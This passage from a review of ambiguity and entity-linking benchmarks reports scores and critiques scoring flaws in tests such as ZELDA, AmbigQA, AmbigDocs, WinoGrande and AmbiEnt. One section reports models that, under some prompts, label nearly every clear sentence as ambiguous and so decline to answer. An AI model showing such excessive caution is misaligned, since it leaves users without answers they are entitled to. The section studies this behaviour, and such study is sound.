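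Some of those items may have wrong labels. One training example in the paper contains the words "EP embranchement particulier" and has that expansion among its options, but the gold labels mark every option as false.

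## Names shared by several entities

Tests on ordinary names work much like tests on acronyms. In entity linking, a model reads a text with a marked name and picks the entry that the name refers to from a knowledge base, a collection of entries such as Wikipedia's articles. If "Jordan" is marked in "Jordan's paper on topic models", the correct entry is the one for Michael Jordan the researcher. Wikipedia has millions of entries, so a search program usually gives the model a shortlist to choose from.

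### Choosing an entry from a shortlist

Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, compared several ways of making the shortlist. Each search method returned 16 candidates. A language model, such as GPT-5.4-mini, then received the text and a description of each candidate, and replied with a candidate's number. The test was ZELDA, which combines older test sets of news, web pages and social media posts.

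When a language model chose from a shortlist made by plain keyword search, which needs no training, the best F1 was 86.3. The same model reached 88.5 when the shortlist came from a neural search model trained for entity linking. The previous best score, without a language model making the final choice, was 82.3. Adding a good language model for the final choice therefore helped more than training the search.

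As with acronyms, the shortlist may lack the right answer, and some benchmarks leave such items out of the score. The shortlists supplied with ZESHEL, a test built from fan wikis, contain the right entry for only 68% of the names. Haffoudhi and colleagues scored 83.1% on that 68%, using the same method they used for acronyms. Counting the remaining names as errors would lower the score to about 57%.

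### When the right entry is missing

Polat and colleagues also let the model answer "None of the candidates". Under the usual scoring this always counts as an error, even when the shortlist lacks the right entry. They therefore added a score that rewards a justified refusal:

score = (right entries + justified refusals) ÷ (right entries + justified refusals + ½ × errors)

The keyword-search system scored 90.7 on this measure and 86.3 on the usual one, but the two scores are hard to compare because they count wrong links differently. Suppose a model links 80 of 100 names correctly, links 20 wrongly and never refuses. The usual F1 counts each wrong link twice, as a false prediction and as a missed entry, which gives 80 ÷ (80 + ½ × 40), or 80%. The new formula counts each wrong link once, which gives 80 ÷ (80 + ½ × 20), or 89%. The score rises nine points without any refusals, so the keyword-search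 system's rise to 90.7 doesn't show how well it recognised missing entries.

Scoring the names with no right entry separately is more informative. *Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026) does this for historical documents, which mention many people and places that no knowledge base covers. Depending on the collection, the search stage handled 83% to 89% of the names correctly when an entry existed, but only 17% to 41% when none did, because it often returned a plausible entry anyway. Haffoudhi and colleagues had a similar problem with job skills, 45% of which had no entry. A program that always answered "unknown" beat every system they tested.

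*It's All About the Confidence* (2026) describes a partial remedy of asking the model whether any candidate matches before asking which one does. This made models less likely to default to a listed candidate, but on a collection where nearly every name had an entry, it also made them reject too many correct candidates.

Newer models can do much better, at least on modern names. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built a knowledge base from facts supplied by GPT-5.1. For each name in a fact, a model had to decide whether the knowledge base already had an entry for the entity it referred to. For example, "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric is a film, so it needs a separate entry even if the city already has one. The model could choose one of the five most similar entries, "None of the above"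 or "Unsure".

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini each matched the human label on 99 of 100 such decisions. The smaller GPT-5-nano matched it on 86, and 10 of its 14 errors were on the 50 names that needed a new entry. Some of the decisions were probably easy, because when there was a matching entry, it was listed first about 88% of the time.

### Reading the interpretation off an answer

A list of candidates shows the model that the name is ambiguous. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) asked factual questions without a list and inferred the model's interpretation from its answer. If a model answers "Provide the founding year for Apple" with 1976, it has interpreted Apple as the company. The researchers scored only the interpretation, so a wrong year would also have counted as correct.

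They used 49 names, each of which belongs to a company and also to an animal, a fruit, a mythical figure, a person, a place or an abstract idea. They put these names to six models in four studies:

- **Knowledge:** the model describes each reading when told which one is meant, as in "fruit Apple". In an additional test, it answers yes or no when asked whether the name can mean anything else.
- **Preference:** the model groups a set of names by what they have in common, which shows whether it thinks first of companies or of, say, animals.
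- **Application:** the model gives a property that is supposed to fit only one reading, such as a founding year or a date of birth.
- **Self-check:** the model confirms or denies the facts it gave in the application study.

Every model could describe both readings of every name, because the team had removed any name that a model failed to recognise. The table shows how the models did on the yes-or-no question and in the application study, where some questions stated the type ("company Apple") and others did not.

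| Model | Recognised that the name is ambiguous | Correct reading, type not stated | Correct reading, type stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 86.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.3% | 70.5% | 93.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 43.3% | 75.6% | 82.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.6% | 76.6% | 92.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.6% | 81.7% | 88.8% |

(The paper gives Mixtral 93.1% in the first column, but its scores for the six types of name average 33.6%.)

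The study reports that models took the correct reading in 85% of cases overall, but this includes questions that state the entity's type, such as "company Apple", and so are hardly ambiguous. When the type was not stated, the average was 80.0%. Models did better on the readings they preferred in the grouping study (85.4%) than on the alternatives (74.5%).

### Why the three formats disagree

GPT-3.5 could describe both readings of all 49 names. When asked directly, it identified fewer than a third of them as ambiguous, yet it used the correct reading in 82% of the factual questions. Mistral 7B identified far more of the names as ambiguous but used the correct reading less often.

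The formats test different abilities. Describing "fruit Apple" requires knowledge about apples but no disambiguation, because the prompt specifies the meaning. Giving Apple's founding year requires choosing the meaning that fits the question, but a model can do this without identifying any other meaning. The yes-or-no question requires the model to recall a second meaning unprompted and count it as a meaning. Mixtral, for example, answered that Eagle Creek could only be a place, then mentioned Eagle Creek luggage as a use of the name.

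Yes-or-no answers were also unreliable for facts that a model could state correctly. In a follow-up to the self-check, GPT-3.5 answered that Walt Disney was not born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that date as the correct one. A low score on the ambiguity question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about the other meaning.

The factual questions have a different weakness, because some fit both readings. None of the six models took "Jaguar" to be the animal when asked for its speed, but Jaguar also makes cars, which have speeds too. Only two took "Apple" to be the fruit when asked for its colour, and Llama 3 suggested silver and space grey, which are colours of Apple's products. Sedova and colleagues acknowledge that the properties may be ambiguous. Judging by their results for individual names, when the type was not stated, models took the correct reading in about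 94% of the founding-year questions and 67% of the others. That gap is more than twice as large as the one between preferred and alternative readings.

The researchers attribute the models' preferences mainly to popularity, which they measured by Wikipedia page views. This explanation fits some of the clearest failures. Boeing's page had about 16 times as many views as the page of its founder, William Boeing, and no model took "Boeing" to be a person when asked for a date of birth. Tesla the inventor's page had more views than Tesla the company's, and five of the six models chose the inventor. But the jaguar's page had more views than the car maker's, so popularity can't explain the answers about speed.

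### Several answers to one question

Sometimes a question has no single intended reading. One person typed "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" into Google. The answer is 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for his son, Clay Matthews III, who also played American football. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) collected annotations for 14,042 Google search questions and found that more than half had several plausible answers. In a sample of 100, shared or unclear names accounted for 23% of the questions. More often, the question did not specify which event or property it was about.

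A model has to find every plausible answer and pair each one with a slightly edited question that has only that answer. Credit for a pair depends on both parts:

credit = 0 if the answer is wrong, otherwise the similarity between the edited question and the reference question

Precision is the total credit divided by the number of pairs the model gives, and recall is the total credit divided by the number of reference pairs. The final score is their F1. The simplest version sets the similarity to 1, so it scores only the answers. Another uses BLEU, and a third, EDIT-F1, compares only the words that the model and the reference added to or removed from the original question.

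The table applies the three versions to some invented replies to the Matthews question, ignoring punctuation.

| Reply | Answers only | BLEU | EDIT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures, with "Jr." and "III" added correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 91.5, with "III" added | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both figures, with "Jr." and "III" swapped | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Both figures, with "the elder" and "the younger" added correctly | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |

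Scoring only the answers misses the swap, which gives each man the other's total. BLEU lowers the score for the swap, but it lowers it even more for a correct reply in different words. EDIT-F1 catches the swap but also gives no credit for "the elder" and "the younger". None of these methods properly separates the swapped reply from the correct reworded one, although a model grader with the reference pairs probably could.

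The reference answers are also imperfect, since people can easily miss a reading. Two annotators who answered the same questions independently reached an agreement of only 60.8 F1. Another annotator therefore reviewed the development and test answers, and on a sample of 50 reviewed questions, agreement with the researchers' own answers reached 89.0. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) still lists several kinds of fault, including missing readings, wrong answers and questions that have only one answer as worded. It repairs 96 questions by hand and adds four new ones.

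*ASQA* (2022) reuses 6,790 of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions but requires a single paragraph that covers all the answers. Later work uses AmbigQA in simulated conversations where a model can ask what the user means.

### Documents about different people with the same name

A model answering from memory may miss one meaning of a shared name because it lacks information about that person. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) removes this problem by giving the model a passage about each entity along with the question, so the model only has to distinguish the entities.

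The test is based on Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people, places and things that share a name. For each name, a program looked for two passages of about 100 words, about different entities, that shared a run of four to nine words. Such passages usually covered similar topics. GPT-4 then wrote a question that the two passages answered differently. After GPT-4 had written 1,500 questions, the researchers trained the smaller Llama 2 13B on the good ones to write the rest. Llama 2 also searched passages about other entities with the same name for further answers, and automatic checks removed those that the passages didn't support.

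The result is 36,098 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found wrong answers in 4% and passages that mixed up two of the entities in another 2%.

### Scoring answers about Judge Day

One question is "In which state was Judge Day born?" The passages are about Charles Bernard Day (born in Alabama), Edward William Day (Rhode Island), and William Louis Day (Ohio).

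Answer recall is the share of each correct answer's words that appear in the reply, averaged over the three judges. Entity recall does the same for the words of each judge's name, leaving out "Judge" and "Day" because they are in the question. Entity-answer recall multiplies the two for each judge before averaging:

entity-answer recall = average of (share of the name's words × share of the answer's words)

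Lee and colleagues also sort replies into five types.

| Reply | Type | Answer recall | Entity-answer recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Bernard Day was born in Alabama, Edward William Day in Rhode Island and William Louis Day in Ohio. | Complete | 1 | 1 |
| William Louis Day was born in Ohio and Charles Bernard Day in Alabama. | Partial | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Judge Day was born in Ohio. | Ambiguous | 0.33 | 0 |
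| Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio. | Merged | 1 | 0 |
| The context does not provide information. | No answer | 0 | 0 |

The merged reply has perfect answer recall because it lists every correct state, but it implies that one judge was born in three places. Its entity-answer recall is zero because it names none of the judges. Lee and colleagues consider merged replies the most problematic type. In a real example, Llama 2 7B combined two senators called Grundy into one who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

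A program assigns the types by matching words. A judge counts as properly answered if the reply contains at least half the words of the state and at least one of the judge's two given names. This can misclassify replies when entities share a given name. For example, "Charles Day was born in Alabama, and William Day in Rhode Island or Ohio" would count as complete, because "William" matches both Edward William Day and William Louis Day. Its entity-answer recall would be 0.5, even though it doesn't make clear which William was born where.

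The program also doesn't check which name goes with which state. A reply that gave all three full names but assigned every judge to the wrong state would count as complete and have an entity-answer recall of 1. AmbigQA's EDIT-F1 would catch such a swap, provided the model wrote its reply as edited questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but found no swapped pairs in the 600 replies they inspected. Differences in spelling, such as "organisation" and "organization", did cause some errors. On a sample of 500 replies, agreement between the program and a human annotator had a kappa of 0.83, almost as high as the 0.85 between two people.

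### What a single accuracy score would hide

The table shows how often five models gave each type of reply when given only relevant passages. All five are old, so the results are more useful for judging the scoring than for judging current performance.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer | Entity-answer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 25% | 12% | 21% | 3% | 0.473 |
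| Mistral 7B | 33% | 42% | 4% | 19% | 2% | 0.465 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 32% | 15% | 21% | 5% | 0.372 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13% | 34% | 23% | 23% | 8% | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 47% | 19% | 20% | 7% | 0.234 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy is 7% if only complete replies count as correct, and about 93% if any reply that includes a correct answer counts. Neither figure shows that nearly half its replies were partial (incomplete, but giving a name with the answer) or that a fifth merged different entities.

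Entity-answer recall can hide differences too. GPT-4 and Mistral 7B have almost the same score, but GPT-4 gave both complete and ambiguous replies more often, while Mistral more often covered only some of the entities. A partial reply may be useless to a user asking about one particular judge, but the name in it at least shows whether it is about the right person.

The instructions probably caused some of the failures, because they told models to answer using only the passages but didn't ask them to cover every entity. When the team added two examples of complete replies to the prompt, GPT-4's share of complete replies rose from 39% to 59% and its share of merged replies fell from 21% to 13%. All five models could find most of the individual answers when given one passage at a time, with entity-answer recall between 0.76 and 0.84. GPT-4's remaining difficulty was therefore mostly in combining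 the passages.

Irrelevant passages made the task harder. When the researchers added search results to bring the set to five passages, GPT-4's entity-answer recall fell from 0.473 to 0.358.

### Names that look like something else

A name can also be confusing when it only resembles another. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* with AMBENCH, a set of more than 12,000 real human names, each one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, medical syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, the surname Adomite resembles the mineral name adamite. The team removed any name that also belonged to something other than a person.

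They put each name into short texts that would suit either kind of entity, such as "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site." They then prompted each model to find personal information in the texts, as a company might do to remove names from its records. The table shows the share of names the models found.

| Model | All AMBENCH names | Mineral-like names | Common first names |
|---|---|---|---|
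| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 60% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86% | 58% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 47% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 12% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 10% | 98.1% |

Llama's lead is misleading because about 4.5% of the names it gave on AMBENCH were invented, compared with 0.02% for GPT-5.

A model that misses a name hasn't necessarily misread the text. The researchers wrote the texts to fit both readings, and the gold label is "person" only because nothing else has that exact name. When 204 volunteers classified some of the names that models often got wrong, they recognised 66% as people. They also classified 40% of the real places, minerals and other non-human entities as people, so the context evidently wasn't enough for them to tell either.

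For privacy, though, it makes sense to expect a model to flag doubtful words, because a missed name can expose someone. Prompting can make a model more cautious. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 78% of the AMBENCH names with the ordinary prompt and 95% when the prompt included a warning about unusual names and an example very similar to the test items. It reported hardly any false names in either case. Much of its original shortfall therefore came from failing to flag unfamiliar words that it could recognize as names.

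Pham and colleagues also tested the prompts from Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its Claude models without revealing private details. On average, 3.9% of the summaries included the ambiguous name, compared with 18.2% when the user's message asked to keep the name intact. The request made no difference for common first names.

The newest models in the study have closed most of the gap. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which the team added after the paper was accepted, found 92% to 93% of the AMBENCH names and had a false-name rate of 0.0%. The researchers conclude that the benchmark now needs harder items.

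## Sentences with more than one reading

A sentence can be ambiguous even when every word and name in it is clear. *Trick or Neat* includes the sentence "An enraged cow injured a farmer with an ax", where either the farmer or the cow has the ax. Linguists call this an attachment ambiguity, because "with an ax" can attach to "a farmer" or to "injured". "A child climbed every tree" has a scope ambiguity. Either one child climbed all the trees, or a different child may have climbed each one. English speakers generally prefer the first kind of reading, according to *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025). In "Chloe told Emma that she was sad", the pronoun "she" can refer to either woman.

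### How to write down a reading

No dictionary lists a sentence's readings, and a grammar program that generates them often produces far too many. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a collection in which 5% of the sentences have at least 650,000 possible analyses. Benchmark makers therefore pick out the few readings that matter and represent each one by a paraphrase, by what follows from it, or by the person or thing a pronoun refers to.

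Paraphrases suit almost any kind of ambiguity. *LaViSA* (2026) has 1,503 ambiguous sentences, each with two or three clearer versions, and a model must choose the version that matches a picture. The paper considers having models write the clearer version themselves, but objects that metrics such as BERTScore depend heavily on the language model behind them. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) uses written answers. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars contributed its 236 questions, each with an ideal answer. A question about an ambiguous sentence may ask what the sentence could mean and why the context doesn't decide between the meanings.

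### Winograd schemas

Questions about pronouns are easier to score, because the answer is usually one of two nouns in the sentence. In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed using pronouns to test whether computers have common sense. He started from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema.

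*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the challenge's rules. The two sentences in a pair may differ only in a word or two, and both must be so natural that readers ideally don't notice the ambiguity. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, and the model picks one of the two nouns. A simple strategy such as always choosing the nearest noun does no better on average than guessing, because it is right for one sentence in the pair and wrong for the other.

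Word associations were harder to rule out. In one pair, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired in one sentence and removed in the other. People repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so a program can solve both sentences by relying only on which words tend to occur together. Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set (13.6%) have this weakness.

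The set was also small, since even an experienced writer could produce only about three schemas an hour. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid crowdworkers to write a much larger one and used a program to remove the giveaways. The program represented each question as numbers taken from RoBERTa, a language model, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of the questions. It discarded each question that at least 75% of the classifiers not trained on it answered correctly, then repeated the process until few questions met that threshold. This left 12,282 of about 44,000 questions.

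One discarded question was about a monkey that played with some balls and ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. The monkey likes the balls and "exciting" is a positive word, so matching the tone is enough to tell that "them" means the balls.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the remaining questions, against 94.0% for people. Part of that gap is by design, because the filter had removed questions that RoBERTa's own representations made easy. The specialised systems' zero scores on hardEN had a similar cause. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa scored 90.1% on Levesque's original test, where another system had scored 72.5% six months earlier. In a 2016 competition, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 similar questions.

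Kocijan and colleagues conclude that models beat the challenge without acquiring common sense. The possible explanations they cite include leftover giveaways and the presence of test sentences in the training data. The second is plausible for the original set, since *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.2% of that set's sentences occur in RedPajama, a large collection of training text.

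Gevers and colleagues also checked WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions and found that 82 broke the rules, for example by containing grammatical errors. They rewrote the rest so that the blank came at the end. All ten models compared did worse on the rewritten questions, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%. The researchers take this as evidence that WinoGrande overstates the models' reasoning ability.

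But some of the drop could come from the scoring, which changed along with the wording. For an original question, the program puts each option in the blank and compares the probabilities the model gives to the rest of the sentence. In a rewritten question nothing follows the blank, so the program has to compare the probabilities of the options themselves, a method that may favour common words.

Every question in these tests has one accepted referent, so a model never has to detect that a sentence is ambiguous. A good Winograd sentence hardly seems ambiguous to people.

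### AmbiEnt: one sentence, several labels

Liu and colleagues built AmbiEnt for sentences with more than one plausible reading. It adapts natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). AmbiEnt accepts a set of labels for each pair, whereas ordinary inference tests accept only one.

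For example, one premise is "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis is "John and Anna are not a couple". If they are married to each other, the premise contradicts the hypothesis. If each is married, but possibly to someone else, the label is neutral. The gold annotation therefore includes both labels, each with a premise rewritten to have only that reading.

AmbiEnt has 1,645 pairs, of which 35.2% have more than one label. The researchers selected or wrote 142 of the pairs, and InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, generated the rest. Then 37 linguistics students labelled the generated pairs, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

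Relatively few of the pairs in AmbiEnt involve attachment, scope or pronouns. In a sample of the ambiguous pairs, the largest group (44.8%) involved pragmatic ambiguity, as in "I'm afraid", which can express worry or regret. Another 20.0% involved word meanings. Syntactic ambiguity accounted for 8.6%, scope for 7.6% and reference for 2.9%. A low score on AmbiEnt is therefore only weak evidence that a model has trouble with sentence structure.

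The labels seem sound. Nine crowdworkers judged each ambiguous pair, and when they had to choose a single label, their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.12. It rose to 0.67 on the rewritten versions, so the sentences, rather than careless labelling, had caused much of the disagreement. For 89.7% of the pairs, the majority accepted every listed reading and agreed with its label.

### Four tests on the same pairs

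In the first test, the prompt states that the premise or hypothesis is ambiguous, and the model has to write out the readings and label each one. Crowdworkers marked 50 answers per model, accepting an answer only if every reading was plausible and had the right label. The test also uses EDIT-F1, the AmbigQA metric that compares added and deleted words.

The second test gives the model one possible reading of an ambiguous sentence and four statements about it. It is true that the sentence "may mean" this and that it "does not necessarily mean" this. It is false that the sentence "cannot mean" this or "can only mean" this.

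The third test requires no instructions. The model continues a rewritten sentence 100 times, and a program measures how much less probable those continuations are after the ambiguous original:

gap = average of [log P(continuation after the rewritten sentence) − log P(continuation after the ambiguous sentence)]

The program calculates the same gap for a distractor, in which a related noun replaces one noun in the sentence, such as "library" for "school". The model passes if the distractor has a larger gap than every real reading. Passing would mean that the model assigns higher probability to continuations of all the readings than to continuations of a different sentence.

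| Model | Written readings that people accepted | EDIT-F1 | True-or-false accuracy | Continuation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32% | 18.0 | 63.0% | not tested |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 18% | 13.0 | 57.7% | not tested |
| LLaMA 65B | 10% | 10.0 | 55.0% | 68.9% |
| InstructGPT | 4% | 14.5 | 49.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-3 | 2% | 10.1 | 57.8% | 75.7% |
| FLAN-T5 | 0% | 5.2 | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Random guessing | not applicable | not applicable | 50% | 32.8% |

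The models rank very differently across the tests. FLAN-T5 ranked first on the continuation test but wrote no acceptable set of readings. InstructGPT scored higher than ChatGPT on EDIT-F1, although people accepted two of InstructGPT's 50 answers and nine of ChatGPT's.

Liu and colleagues compare GPT-4's 32% with the 89.7% for their own dataset. This is a fair comparison of two sets of written readings. However, the 89.7% comes from crowdworkers judging readings that trained linguists wrote and others reviewed, so it is not a human score on GPT-4's task. Ordinary people writing the readings unaided might do much worse.

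The 32% may also be too high. One premise was "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams." ChatGPT gave two disambiguations, one adding that he therefore follows his dreams and the other that he therefore does not. Each addition allows only one reading, so it can pass the crowdworkers' check, but neither explains whether following his dreams is his mother's advice or his reason for ignoring it.

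On the true-or-false test, GPT-4 got all four statements right for only 2.5% of the readings, below the 6.25% expected from random guessing. It also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, accepting that the sentence could mean either one, that it could mean only the first, and that it could mean only the second.

A high score on this test would be less informative than a low one. Every reading in the test is one the sentence can have, so whether a statement is true depends only on which of the four phrases it uses. A program that always accepted "may mean" and "does not necessarily mean", and always rejected the other two, would score 100% even if it ignored the sentence.

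The continuation test has a similar weakness. A continuation of a sentence about a library is unlikely to follow one about a school, whether or not the model captures both readings of the school sentence. FLAN-T5 may have done well just by keeping to the topic.

The fourth test includes both ambiguous and unambiguous pairs, and the model has to give the exact set of labels for each. Liu and colleagues tested small models trained on earlier inference data, and the best got 43.6% right. They give the chance score as 1/7, or 14.3%, because three labels can form seven non-empty sets. But nearly two thirds of the pairs have only one label, so a program that guessed a single label at random would get about 22%.

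### Newer models on AmbiEnt

*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 62 ambiguous pairs and 62 unambiguous ones. The models could answer "Ambiguous" instead of giving a label. With one prompt, neither model gave that answer for any ambiguous pair. With another, which told them to stop and consider whether they had enough context, GPT-4o flagged 13 of the 62 and Llama flagged one. Both models labelled about 70% of the unambiguous pairs correctly.

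These results look worse than GPT-4's, but GPT-4 had been told that there was an ambiguity and had to explain it, while GPT-4o had to notice it. The inference task also lets an unsure model default to "neutral". The scores for GPT-4o don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) still uses the dataset to check whether measures of a model's uncertainty are higher for ambiguous pairs.

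### Asking whether a sentence is ambiguous

The most direct way to test whether a model notices ambiguity is with a yes-or-no question. *Trick or Neat* starts from 40 textbook examples and changes words to produce 1,529 sentences, 671 of them ambiguous. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" stays ambiguous if "telescope" is changed to "binoculars", but counts as unambiguous if it is changed to "book", because nobody uses a book to see. Four open models with roughly seven billion parameters each had to classify every sentence as ambiguous or not. Two prompts were worded plainly, and six others specified the words to answer with, such as "True or False" or "False or True".

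The wording of the prompt sometimes changed accuracy a great deal. On sentences with ambiguous words, Qwen 2.5 scored 61.7% when the prompt asked for "True or False", 58.8% when it put "no" first, and 31.2% when it put "yes" first. Mistral's accuracy on phonological ambiguity ranged from 17.7% to 81.9% across prompts. The paper nevertheless describes most of the models as insensitive to the prompt, which better fits the results on syntactically ambiguous sentences, where Qwen's scores stayed between 40.9% and 47.9%.

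This difference probably arises because the score is plain accuracy, which depends on how often a model answers "yes". Gemma answered "yes" to almost everything and scored about 27% on the ambiguous words and 53% on the syntactic sentences, so those figures must be close to the shares of ambiguous sentences in the two sets. A program that always answered "no" would therefore get about 73% on the first set, more than Qwen's best score. Qwen could have gone from 31% to 62% by answering "no" more often, without getting better at telling ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones. On the syntactic set, "yes" and "no" are correct about equally often, so answering "no" more often would change little.

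Accuracy on AmbiEnt's premises has the same problem. Mistral had the best average, 70.3%, but Gemma's results imply that always answering no would score slightly higher. Reporting recall separately for ambiguous and unambiguous sentences would solve this.

The question doesn't define "ambiguous". "The man saw the woman with the dress" has two possible structures, but one of them makes no sense, so the sentence is labeled unambiguous. The prompts did mention general knowledge of the world, and three annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.91. But if a model answers yes because the grammar allows two structures, its answer is marked wrong even though it is correct about the grammar.

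The researchers also trained a simple classifier on internal numbers from two of the models for 142 variants of the telescope sentence. It separated ambiguous variants from unambiguous ones with over 90% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the models contain this information but fail to use it in their answers. However, the sentences varied so little that the classifier may only have learned which nouns refer to things people look through.

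### Resolving a pronoun or noticing that it is ambiguous

A useful assistant should answer when a sentence is clear and hold back when it isn't. Shore and colleagues tested both abilities with 1,930 short sentences about two people, roughly half of them ambiguous. In "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client", most readers take "he" to be Matthew. In "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter", "she" could be Ruth or the aunt.

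The table shows how often each model named the expected person in clear sentences and how often it identified ambiguous sentences as ambiguous. The last column adds the two percentages, which helps to distinguish models that can tell the two kinds of sentence apart from models that simply answer "ambiguous" often. A program that ignored the sentences and answered "ambiguous" 60% of the time would correctly label 60% of the ambiguous sentences and resolve at most 40% of the clear ones, for a total of no more than 100.

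| Who answered, and how | Clear sentences resolved | Ambiguity noticed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on a five-point scale | 76.8% | 78.5% | 155 |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7% | 22.9% | 111 |
| GPT-4o, could answer "ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% | 125 |
| GPT-4o, told to stop and consider | 37.3% | 89.7% | 127 |
| GPT-4o, asked "Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved" | 5.2% | 99.6% | 105 |
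| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 90.3% | 3.7% | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, could answer "ambiguous" | 86.2% | 5.5% | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% | 118 |
| o3, told to stop and consider | 36.0% | 84.5% | 121 |

Prompts that made a model detect more ambiguity usually made it resolve fewer clear sentences. The last GPT-4o prompt in the table presupposes an ambiguity, and with it GPT-4o called nearly every sentence ambiguous. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, did no better than GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that training rewards confident guesses over expressing uncertainty. That could explain the answers to the plain question, but not the excessive caution with the other prompts.

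The scoring inflates the human results. People could answer "definitely" or "probably" for either Matthew or Joshua, or "mostly ambiguous". "Probably" counted both as a correct answer on a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity of an unclear one. With most prompts, the models had to choose between a name and "ambiguous". If only "definitely" counts as resolving a clear sentence, people score 50.9%, and their total falls to 129, about the same as GPT-4o's best. That is too strict, since "probably Matthew" is a sensible answer to a sentence that only leans towards Matthew. The real gap between people and models is presumably somewhere between the gaps under the two scoring methods.

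Shore and colleagues also acknowledge that the sentences they count as clear are not entirely unambiguous. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", more context could make "he" refer to Joshua. Some of GPT-4o's errors on these sentences therefore reflected only excessive caution.

### Chinese sentences from 18 patterns

Collecting ambiguous sentences by hand is slow. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead generated them from 18 grammatical patterns that a Chinese linguist had identified as potentially ambiguous. One pattern is three nouns in a row, as in a phrase that can mean an imported engine for aircraft or an engine for imported aircraft. Language models wrote sentences to fit each pattern. A grammar program and DeepSeek-R1 then checked the sentences, and two people reviewed those that DeepSeek-R1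 classified as ambiguous.

The result, CHA-Gen, has 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 unambiguous sentences. The human review concentrated on the ambiguous ones, so some sentences labeled unambiguous may have a second reading that the programs missed.

In the three formats, a model had to say whether a sentence was ambiguous, choose the more ambiguous of two similar sentences, or translate a sentence into English 50 times. In the second format, the model saw each pair twice, once in each order. The table shows accuracy on the first two formats when models answered without reasoning.

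| Model | Is it ambiguous? | Which of two is more ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 62.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 47.9% | 55.8% |
| Always "no", or random choice | 57.7% | 50% |

Only two of the 12 models beat always answering no, and none exceeded 56% on the comparison. The comparison is the better measure because a general tendency to answer yes can't affect it. Many models gave one answer much more often than the other, and writing out their reasoning made most of them more balanced.

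Reasoning also showed why models failed. Qwen3 32B sometimes identified only one reading and sometimes attributed the ambiguity to the wrong source, such as the vagueness of "scientific evidence". In another case, it described both readings of a phrase about damaged machinery (all the damaged machines, or machines with total damage) but answered no because the first was more likely. It evidently applied a narrower definition of ambiguity than the benchmark did.

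### What repeated translations reveal

The translation format avoids this problem by never mentioning ambiguity. A program groups the 50 translations by meaning and calculates how spread out they are:

semantic entropy = −sum over meanings of (share × log share)

The entropy is 0 if all 50 translations have the same meaning and about 0.69, using natural logarithms, if they split evenly between two meanings.

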